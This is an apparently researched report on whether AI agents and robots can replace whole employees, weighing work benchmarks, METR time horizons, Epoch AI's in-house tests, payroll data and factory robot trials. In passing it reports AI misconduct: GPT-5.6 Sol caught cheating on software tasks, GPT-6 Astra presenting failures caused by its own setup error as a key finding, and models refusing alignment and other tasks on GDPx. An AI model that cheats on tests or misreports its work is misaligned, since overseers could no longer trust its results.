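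These are partial scores on the tasks that can be done without an internet connection. A model earns credit for the parts of a task it completes, so a score of 72.6% doesn't mean it finished 72.6% of the tasks. An employer may get no value from a partly finished task. If an agent enters seven out of ten invoices and stops, someone has to work out which three are missing.

The newest test, GDPx, is much harder. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it on 1 November 2026 with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that testers shouldn't choose occupations by their share of GDP, as OpenAI did, because the most capable models will matter most in a few demanding fields. It also argues that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many ordinary tasks.

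GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Both models refuse some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment for safety reasons, and each refusal lowers their score. Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking without those three fields. The score that includes refusals is relevant to an employer in biology, for example, who gets nothing from a model that refuses the work, but it understates what the models can do for employers outside the three fields. GDPx is designed around the hardest fields, so it is a poor guide to whether AI can do bookkeeping.

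### METR's time horizon

To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the task length fell to 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI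 can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

An employer can't hand over a week's work based on that figure, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. GPT-5's two figures imply that b is about 0.8. The table below gives the task lengths at other success rates for a model with a 40-hour horizon, assuming its curve is equally steep. The second row uses the success rate that AI needed in the freelance example when reviewers missed a tenth of failures.

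| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 66% | 1 hour | 18 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 7 hours |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 9 minutes |

The bottom rows are rough because the real relationship isn't this smooth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon can grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes with little improvement in the model.

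The tasks are also a narrow sample of work. METR's original measure uses software tasks, where a program can often check the answer, and AI companies can train models intensively on that kind of problem. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. One asked models to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

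Measurement gets harder as models become able to do longer tasks. Paying people to spend weeks on test tasks is expensive, and for the longest tasks METR relies on estimates of how long a person would need. Models also sometimes cheat. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting.

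Time horizons may not apply to other kinds of work at all. When the center tried to calculate them from the Remote Labor Index, the curve fitted badly because success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. A one-week horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do even an hour of graphic design.

### Why the same model scores so differently

The gaps between tests are enormous even for a single model:

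| Model | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% on GDPval | 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% on GDPval | 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% on APEX-Agents | 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% on APEX-Agents | 12% on GDPx |

GPT-5.2 ran at different effort settings on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but that can't account for the gap of nearly 70 points between its scores. A stricter pass mark doesn't explain the gap either, because GDPval's combined total of wins and ties and the index's automation rate both count the cases where the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Project length doesn't explain it, since longer projects within the index aren't harder for AI.

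Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks mainly involve research and writing, and usually produce documents or spreadsheets. Remote Labor Index tasks mostly involve producing pictures, sound, video and 3D models, which an agent has to look at or listen to in order to check its work. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because agents couldn't do this. The few early successes were in areas where models were already strong, such as image generation, some audio editing, report writing and code for data charts.

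Windfall Trust suggests another reason, that GDPval's instructions are detailed and the freelance briefs are vague, but this looks less convincing. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files were sufficient to complete the project, and went back to the freelancers when something was missing. The ring's brief, for example, wasn't vague about what the client wanted.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. The Remote Labor Index left out a kind of writing that AI could already do, and SemiAnalysis looked for the most demanding fields. A test has to be hard for current models to leave room for future ones to improve, so its designers have a reason to avoid routine work, even though that may be most of the job for an employer.

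Other practices raise scores and can make a model look more useful than it is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that testers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for a particular test.

An overall score is therefore an average over someone else's mix of work. Suppose a small agency gives half its jobs to writers and half to animators, and that GPT-5.2 would do as well on the writing as it did on GDPval and as well on the animation as it did on the Remote Labor Index. Its overall success rate would be about 37%, well below its rate on the writing and well above its rate on the animation. The agency could use AI for most of the writing but should keep paying its animators.

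### Whether the tasks are too self-contained

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents wouldn't show that AI could replace whole professions. In all three, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result, so it can't discover halfway through that the client wanted something else. The tasks are also isolated from a company's policies, habits and plans, and the testers have removed confidential details that might have complicated the work.

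They expect high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. Programmers now write less code by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking the agent's output. In this report's terms, this is assistance with a growing share of the tasks, and the employer still pays the worker.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by November the leading models scored far higher on most tests than February's leading models, but none of the six that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's tasks met Epoch's standard for an employee.

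Still, Brand and Burnham expect models that do better on these tests to be more useful in practice. A model that can prepare a better quote from a price list should save an account manager time, even if it can't take over the account. This expectation is reasonable, but they don't measure the relationship, and nobody knows how much labour an employer saves when a score rises by ten points.

The Center for AI Safety describes the rise in its index as a direct measure of how quickly remote work is being automated. This is largely right for freelance projects. A client who commissions two advertisements needs only the advertisements, and has no reason to hire a freelancer if the AI's version is good enough. Brand and Burnham accept that tidy, self-contained tasks are more realistic for freelancing than for office jobs. The objection about missing context is much weaker here. The main obstacles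 to replacement are that AI fails about five projects in six and that someone has to identify the failures.

The same reading does not apply to employees, because most salaried jobs include some work that Mazeika and colleagues left out of their index, such as tutoring, managing a project or working in a team. The bookkeeper's job, for example, includes phoning the supplier. The researchers suggest that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having trained for the test, would probably have skills general enough to take on new jobs as they appeared. But they acknowledge that a system could score 100% on the index and still do worse than people at the work it omits.

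## What replacing a whole employee requires

A bookkeeper's five-minute call to a supplier produces nothing that a tester could grade, but an employer who replaces the bookkeeper still needs someone or something to make it. Besides finishing tasks, an employee finds out what people want, uses knowledge nobody wrote down, learns over months, coordinates with colleagues, handles rare cases and is accountable for the result.

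### What a job includes besides its tasks

Few bookkeepers work from a written brief. The owner may say only that March looks odd, or say nothing, and the bookkeeper has to notice that a customer who normally pays within ten days hasn't paid for forty. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI agent can find work in this way. A program generates a simulated organisation with job histories, projects, email, chat, calendars and files. The agent gets one employee's workspace and has to work out what needs doing, then do it. The score depends on whether the right facts reached the right people, according to the organisation's own records and rules.

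Part of an employee's job is deciding what needs to be done. Enthusiastic reviews of agents can miss this part because the reviewers do it themselves. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens, and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Its writers tried the model on every practical task they could think of, so the review is a good sign for the model's engineering but doesn't show whether the model could come up with the tasks itself.

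An agent also can't look up what nobody recorded, such as one supplier's habit of sending the same invoice twice every December. Most simulated companies don't test for this. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that they contain only the systems and data their tasks need, without a history of past operations or employees' differing views. In APEX-Agents, for example, every task in a project draws on the same pool of material, so good performance shows that an agent can find answers in the files. A firm can write more down, but people often don't realise a habit is worth recording until a newcomer gets it wrong.

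Learning over months is even harder to test. A rented model doesn't change as a firm uses it, so it can apply a lesson from March in June only by rereading notes or records. *OfficeTown* (2026) simulates organisations in which files, messages and decisions persist and affect later assignments. Simulated professionals hand work to assistants, review it and ask for revisions. The tasks are difficult for the leading models, and training on OfficeTown's data improved models' results on other tests. However, that kind of training improves a model's office work in general without teaching it how a particular owner likes the accounts.

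An agent needs access to its colleagues' tools to coordinate with them, and it largely has that. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can update customer records, organise a calendar and draft summaries in email. It is less clear whether agents can work well with people, because the tests use simulated people. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares how different tests control their simulated colleagues, for instance by limiting what a colleague sees or by checking each run. These controls make the simulated colleagues more consistent, but they don't measure how closely they resemble real ones, who forget what they agreed to, go on holiday and sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked.

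ORGWorld is one of the few such tests with published results for the newest models. It tests 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays where responsibilities change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

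Fable's result is impressive for a whole day's work, but an employer needs many good days in a row. If failures came at random, Fable would complete a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time, and it would fail on about 70 days in a working year of 230. A failure might be a late message or a payment to the wrong company, so the cost could be small or very large. *CoworkerBench* notes that ORGWorld's simulated colleagues follow prewritten scripts. This probably makes the simulated days more orderly than real ones.

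A short test can easily miss rare cases. Suppose one invoice in 500 has a problem that the agent's instructions don't cover. A trial on 100 invoices would include no such case 82% of the time, so the agent could pass without anyone knowing how it handles one. A firm that processes 50,000 invoices a year would get about 100 of them. A good bookkeeper hasn't seen every problem either, but usually recognises that something is strange and stops to ask.

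Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result. An agent has no licence, salary or reputation to lose, so the responsibility falls on the employer or on the company that sells the agent. In many cases this adds a cost that can be priced in. If 1% of an agent's projects contained an unnoticed error that cost $6,000, a seller who guaranteed the work would have to charge at least $60 extra per project. Where the law requires a named person to sign, as on some tax returns, a guarantee isn't enough and the employer has to keep paying that person.

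### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

For the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI gives models the kinds of tasks its own staff do regularly and grades the results by the standards it applies to staff. The project grew out of a February 2026 attempt by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, to automate Ho's own job. AI failed every task, but Ho forecast that it would no longer do so by the end of the decade.

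In the October version, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch AI graded each result with a rubric, a list of what it would expect from an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting an average of 65% of the items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

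An AI model can score 65% on a rubric while doing much less than 65% of the work. If a rubric has 20 items, of which 13 take a person five minutes each and seven take an hour each, a model that meets only the 13 quick ones scores 65% but has done about 13% of the work. Something similar happened in research design, where models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

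In a pilot experiment evaluating other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their tokens too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Most researchers would suspect their own set-up if a fifth of their results were blank. A manager who saw only Astra's summary might well have believed this finding.

Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design had more to do with unwritten knowledge. It had many examples of Epoch's charts to work from, but produced one cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. In general, the leading models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with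 the clearly defined tasks.

Mollick similarly finds that the newest models' weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. They are also harder to put on a reviewer's checklist than an error such as a wrong total.

Hong tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

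Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small and unusual sample. Epoch publishes its work under its own name, and much of it requires original judgement. Bookkeeping is more like the clearly defined tasks on which the models did best, so AI may be closer to the capability threshold for a bookkeeper's tasks than for an Epoch researcher's. But bookkeeping can also involve paper receipts and calls to suppliers, which Epoch's tasks did not include.

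The test was also stricter than a first week at work in one respect, because the models couldn't ask the designer about the chart and then try again, as an unsure new employee could. But it was easier in another, because Epoch told the models what to produce, so they didn't have to notice that a chart was needed. Even matching a new hire wouldn't show that AI could replace a colleague of three years, who has much more context.

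Epoch's choice of tasks also lowers the score. The team removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. If the task had stayed in with a perfect score and all tasks counted equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. Anyone who looks only at the average will underestimate how much of the work Epoch has handed over to AI.

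### When one person can do what is left of ten jobs

Epoch now needs less of someone's time for basic charts, but that person presumably has plenty of other work. The number of people an employer can do without depends on what happens to the work AI doesn't do.

Suppose a firm employs ten bookkeepers, each of whom works 1,870 hours a year at a full cost of about $80,000, and AI replaces 90% of the hours in each job. That leaves 187 hours per job, or 1,870 in total, which is one person's working year. If one bookkeeper can do all the remaining work, the firm's labour bill falls from $800,000 to $80,000.

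This works if the leftover work can wait until the one bookkeeper is free, and if someone who hasn't followed the rest of the job can understand it. Correcting old records might qualify, since the bookkeeper can do one client's records on Monday and another's on Tuesday.

Suppose the remaining tenth consists of questions that each take five minutes to answer, scattered through the year. The bookkeeper who used to do the whole job knew the background, but one who covers ten jobs has to read the correspondence first. If that takes another five minutes per question, the work doubles and the firm needs two people instead of one.

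Urgent work is harder to combine. If each of the ten jobs needed a person a tenth of the time, at unpredictable moments, and couldn't wait, two or more jobs would need someone at the same time 26% of the time. With two people on duty, the firm would be short-handed 7% of the time, and with three, about 1%.

The worst case for the firm is when all ten jobs need a person at the same time. Each job needs a person for 187 hours a year, or about two working days a month. If every client wants the accounts closed in the last two working days of the month, the firm needs ten bookkeepers on those days and none on the others. It could hire ten people for two days a month, but only if it could find ten who knew the clients' books and wanted those hours.

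None of these examples includes the time needed to check the AI's work. In GDPval, experts took 27% as long to review a task as to do it. At that rate, checking work that used to take people 16,830 hours a year would add about 4,500 hours, and the firm would need 3.4 people even if the rest of the leftover work could wait.

| What the remaining tenth is like | People needed for ten jobs | Labour cost per year |
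|---|---|---|
| It can wait and needs no background | 1 | $80,000 |
| Short questions, with equal time to catch up | 2 | $160,000 |
| Urgent, at unpredictable times | 3 | $240,000 |
| It can wait, but people check all the AI's work | 3.4 | $270,000 |
| All of it falls on the same two days each month | 10 | $800,000 |

The firm saves a lot of money in most of these cases, so an employer can cut staff before AI can do a whole job. But even within the same occupation, employers could cut nine jobs in ten or none when AI does 90% of the work.

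A larger employer needs fewer people per job because the urgent moments even out. With 100 jobs instead of ten, 17 people are enough to keep the firm from being short-handed more than 1% of the time, so each person covers about six jobs instead of about three. A small firm with a single bookkeeper has no jobs to combine, but it could pay an outside accountant for 187 hours a year, which would cost about $8,000 at the bookkeeper's full hourly cost. An accountant who serves many such firms is in the same position as the employer with ten jobs, including at the end of the month.

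Employers can also change the work. The firm in the worst case could stagger its clients' deadlines over the month, which might let one or two people do what ten did before. Such changes take time and depend on clients and suppliers as well as the firm.

Over time, automating the easy nine tenths of a job also removes the work that teaches people to do the difficult tenth. The bookkeeper who knows about the December invoices has posted hundreds of ordinary ones. A firm that employs only one such bookkeeper and trains nobody will have to find a replacement when that person leaves. It may be counting on AI to do the remaining tenth by then.

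### Employment by age and exposure

If employers could already replace whole employees cheaply, it should show up in payroll records. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) is the largest regular effort to check. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for one in six US workers. The sample covers 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lab sorts more than 730 occupations by exposure to AI and tracks employment in each group up to April 2026.

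For workers of all ages combined, the difference is modest: employment grew 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The gap is much wider for workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and grew 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over the whole period, their employment fell about 12% in the former and rose about 7% in the latter. Employment fell substantially among young software developers and customer service workers but grew among young home health aides. There are faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

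The two results are consistent because young workers made up only 7.4% of the sample, about 340,000 people. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 12% fall would have removed about 42,000 jobs, less than 1% of the total.

Employment in this age group can also fall without layoffs. Someone who was 22 in November 2022 was 25 or 26 by April 2026, so nearly everyone in the original group has aged out of it. The decline mostly reflects how many young people firms have hired since.

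Replacement by AI is one plausible reason for firms to hire fewer junior staff. Their work tends to be narrower and defined by someone else, and to need less of the judgement and background knowledge that Epoch found lacking in AI. The lab also compared occupations by how people in them use Anthropic's Claude. In occupations where people handed over whole tasks in a larger share of their use, young workers' employment fell or grew more slowly. The share of use in which people worked with the model showed no clear relationship with employment. This is what one would expect if AI reduces employment when it replaces workers but not when it assists them, though it is only a correlation.

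Other studies differ on whether AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose 2025 paper first reported the pattern, found that it remained after they accounted for interest rates and remote work and excluded the technology industry. Lambert and Schindler (2026) also found that junior hiring had fallen in exposed jobs, but they could explain the fall by how suitable those jobs are for remote work.

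Comparing firms should help, because a firm that doesn't use AI can't be replacing people with it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. They also found that firms were removing the exposed tasks from advertisements for junior jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Encouragement is a rough measure of use, since staff may use AI without being encouraged to, or not use it when they are. The US comparison is also imperfect, because firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, such as having hired too many people in 2021.

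Most studies of total employment find little effect from AI. Neither Yale's Budget Lab nor Eckhardt and Goldschlag found a clear effect, and Johnston and Makridis (2026), using data up to 2024, found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker (2026) found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries, but part of that trend may have started before ChatGPT. The evidence suggests that something has reduced the hiring of young people into exposed jobs, that AI is probably part of the cause, and that employers had not replaced experienced staff in large numbers by the spring of 2026.

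The Stanford data reflect the effects of older and much weaker systems. They end in April, before any employer could have used Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and only four months after the point at which Dominski and colleagues estimate that agents came into wide use at work.

### Firms that replaced staff

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. AI could handle a large share of the conversations, but customers still wanted a person for a smaller share.

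Commonwealth Bank of Australia fully reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs. It had announced the cuts in July 2025 after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and offered to let the staff stay.

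IBM seems to have kept using AI agents in place of some human resources employees. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told The Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that the agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred of these employees. He said IBM's total employment had still gone up, because the company had used the savings to hire programmers and salespeople.

All three cases involve large numbers of routine questions, which are the easiest kind of work to hand over and to combine. They also involve systems at least a year and a half older than Fable 5.2, so Klarna's and the bank's difficulties are poor evidence of what would happen if they tried again now. The cases are well known partly because the companies talked about them. A firm that quietly replaced three clerks would not make the news, whether the change went smoothly or the firm later hired them back.

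### Why layoffs and slow adoption are hard to interpret

When a company blames AI for layoffs, it is usually the only source for that explanation. Investors may prefer hearing about greater efficiency to hearing about falling sales or overhiring. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, since AI bills for the heaviest users can exceed a salary, or because managers expect future systems to do the work. In both cases the layoffs are related to AI, but no AI system is doing the job yet.

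A job cut counts as replacement only if the work continues. If a firm dismisses ten bookkeepers, we need to know whether the accounts still close on time, whether the remaining staff or a contractor abroad now do them, and whether total costs are still lower a year later. Layoff announcements rarely include this information. Commonwealth Bank's announcement, for example, seemed to show that AI had replaced 45 people, until the union said that other employees were answering the phones.

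Replacement can also happen without layoffs. If two of the ten bookkeepers leave each year and the firm doesn't fill their places, the team halves in two and a half years without anyone losing a job. Layoff counts don't include these unfilled places or the young people whom firms didn't hire.

Slow adoption is equally ambiguous, because a firm may have good reasons to wait even when AI can do the work. Suppose an agent would save a firm $8,000 a year, and that setting it up costs $20,000 now but will cost $10,000 next year. By waiting a year, the firm gives up $8,000 in savings and avoids $10,000 in costs, so it should wait. If the set-up cost is likely to fall again the year after, it may wait longer. Other firms have too little work of one kind to recover the set-up cost. Some would first have to rearrange deadlines, contracts and responsibilities to combine the remaining parts of several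 jobs.

Hong and colleagues suggest another reason why AI's economic effects may lag behind its test scores. If a model meets 65% of Epoch's rubric, a person still has to find and fix every mistake, so Epoch doesn't hand the task over. It may still not do so when the next model meets 85%. AI can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on employment, then affect it quickly once models meet the standard for many tasks at about the same time. The chart-making task has already followed this pattern.

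Surveys of AI use also don't show how much work employers have stopped paying people to do. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some recent surveys show a decline in its use at work.

Replacement may appear sooner in new companies than in old ones, because new companies can organise the work around AI from the start and have nobody to dismiss. A firm founded in 2026 might never hire a bookkeeper. This can't appear in the Stanford sample, which includes only firms that were in ADP's records for the full five years.

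## What robots must be able to do

A new company that uses AI instead of hiring a bookkeeper may still need a person to unload its deliveries. The capability threshold for that job is harder to test than the one for computer work. A robot can't unload a pallet ten times and keep the best attempt, as an AI agent can when writing a report, and its mistakes can break things or hurt people.

### Five parts of physical ability

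To take over a warehouse worker's job, a robot has to do well on five measures:

| Ability | How an employer could measure it |
|---|---|
| Handling varied objects | Share of the items in the building that the robot can move without dropping or damaging them |
| Working safely near people | Injuries and near misses per thousand hours, without a cage |
| Keeping a human pace | Correct picks per hour, including time lost to stops |
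| Recovering from mistakes | Minutes of human help per hour of robot work |
| Taking on a new task | Time from the first instruction to useful work, and whether it takes an engineer |

Improving one of these often makes another worse. A robot that moves slowly is safer but picks less. A cage protects people but rules out any job where people and robots share the aisles. Black (2026) writes in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that most existing automation either works behind a cage or repeats one task, and argues that humanoid robots won't sell widely until they can do several jobs alongside people. Agility Robotics designed the latest version of Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories, to put down its load and squat when it meets a safety situation it can't interpret. Each stop takes time away from picking, so Digit may be much slower in a busy aisle than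 in an empty one.

How much a robot gets done also depends on how long it works each day. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), Epoch AI's February review of robot tests, found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. It says that working 20 hours a day makes up for a robot's slowness, but 20 hours is only two and a half times an eight-hour shift. A robot at a third of human speed would therefore do 83% of a person's daily work, and one at a tenth would do 25%. Long hours also don't help when other people are waiting for the robot. If an assembly line needs a part every minute, a robot that takes three minutes holds up the line no matter how many hours it works.

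### Why touch and grip are hard for machines

People can find a key in a coat pocket by touch, turn it between their fingers and pull it out past a handkerchief. This is very hard for robots, even though the AI controlling them may be able to prove theorems. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

People get a great deal of information from their skin. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). When a glass starts to slip, the fingertips detect it and the grip tightens before the glass falls. A camera often can't see the contact because the fingers are in the way. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes touch sensors as more expensive, more delicate and far less developed than cameras.

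Handling objects also requires precision. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Once it touches the glass, it also has to control how much force it applies. Soft objects are also difficult because they change shape as the robot moves them. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

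Robots also have much less data to learn from. A language model can train on billions of pages that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces their fingers apply while packing a box.

### How robot models turn images into movement

Most of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Engineers usually start from a model already trained on text and images, which, as Holson explains, contains some information about teapots and water before anyone trains it to fill a teapot. A person then guides the robot through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times, and the engineers train the model to produce the same movements from the same kind of images.

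An older factory robot moves to fixed coordinates and closes its gripper, whether or not anything is there. A vision-language-action model computes each small movement from current camera images, so if a bracket is a few centimetres left of its usual position, the arm moves left to reach it.

Longer jobs usually need a second model to plan. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a planning model that divides the job into steps and gives the action model an instruction in ordinary language for each one. In an earlier DeepMind system, built on Gemini 2, the planner ran in the cloud and updated its plan four times a second, while the action model sent 50 commands a second to the motors, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*. The arm could therefore adjust about a dozen times between plan updates. The planner also has to detect when a step has gone wrong. A newer version does this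 from live video instead of still pictures, so it can catch a failure partway through a step, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

Broad training seems to help. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A broadly trained model that engineers then adapted to each task did at least as well as single-task models on nearly all tasks.

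General-purpose language models can also control robots. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Artificial Analysis tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is impressive for models not built for robotics, but it is weaker evidence about warehouse work, because contact and friction are among the hardest things to simulate accurately and a simulated robot can't injure anyone.

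### The 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz

The best-known factory result of 2026 comes from Google DeepMind. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model. DeepMind tested the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2. The robot moved loose metal brackets from bins to designated containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

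The robot also had to put the brackets in the order the line needs them. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind didn't disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line was moving. It is also unclear whether one success means one bracket or one full container, which makes a large difference. If a container holds ten brackets, a robot that places each bracket correctly 96% of the time fills only 66% of containers without a mistake. To fill 96% of containers correctly, it would have to get about 99.6% of brackets right.

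A measured success rate is also more reliable when it comes from more trials. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99.5%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%. A carmaker would also want to know what happened in the 4% of attempts that failed. If the robot drops a bracket and stops, someone loses a few minutes, but if it puts the wrong bracket in the container, it may cause a fault further down the line.

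DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task, and speed rose by 20% to 30%. These gains are relative to earlier results, some of which were low. The previous model could walk and crouch as well as use its hands, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). With five-fingered hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and it succeeded 32% of the time on a task with a dustpan, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Even if the new model doubled the success rate on the dustpan task, it would still fail more than a third of the time.

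Other carmakers are running similar trials. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, humanoid robots from Figure move components from containers into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, BMW's vice president for logistics, told The New York Times that the robots were still slower than people but developing quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. BMW has little reason to understate its own results, so his statement is fairly good evidence.

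### How much human help a robot needs

Suppose a warehouse robot attempts 60 picks an hour and succeeds at 96% of them. If a person needs three minutes to resolve each failure, the 2.4 failures an hour take 7.2 minutes of human work, or 12% of one worker's time.

This suggests that one person could look after eight robots, but several can fail at once, and some would then stand still until the person reached them. If failures happen at random and some take longer to fix than others, an average of 1.8 of the eight robots will be out of action at any moment, so each will run 78% of the time. With four robots per person, each would run 86% of the time, but the employer would pay for twice as much help per robot.

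The 12% also compares the robot with a person who makes 60 picks an hour. If a person makes 180, the employer needs three such robots to replace an hour of that person's work, and together they need 36% of a worker. The share of human work that remains is

failure rate × hours of help per failure × picks a person makes per hour

| Robot's success rate | Person makes 60 picks an hour | 180 picks | 500 picks |
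|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 90% | 250% |
| 96% | 12% | 36% | 100% |
| 99% | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The robot's own speed doesn't appear in the formula, because a faster robot also fails more often per hour. If a person needs three minutes to fix each failure, a robot with a 96% success rate saves no labour at a job where people make 500 picks an hour, so it wouldn't cut costs even if it were free. At fast jobs, the difference between 96% and 99.9% therefore determines whether a robot can replace anyone, though that difference is hard to see in a video.

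A robot that corrects its own mistakes needs less help. If it notices half of its failed picks and succeeds on a second try, every figure in the table halves. Shorter interruptions also lower these figures. A remote worker who can free a gripper in 30 seconds reduces the 36% to 6%, but can't pick up a box that has fallen behind a shelf.

### Results in warehouses, laundries and unfamiliar homes

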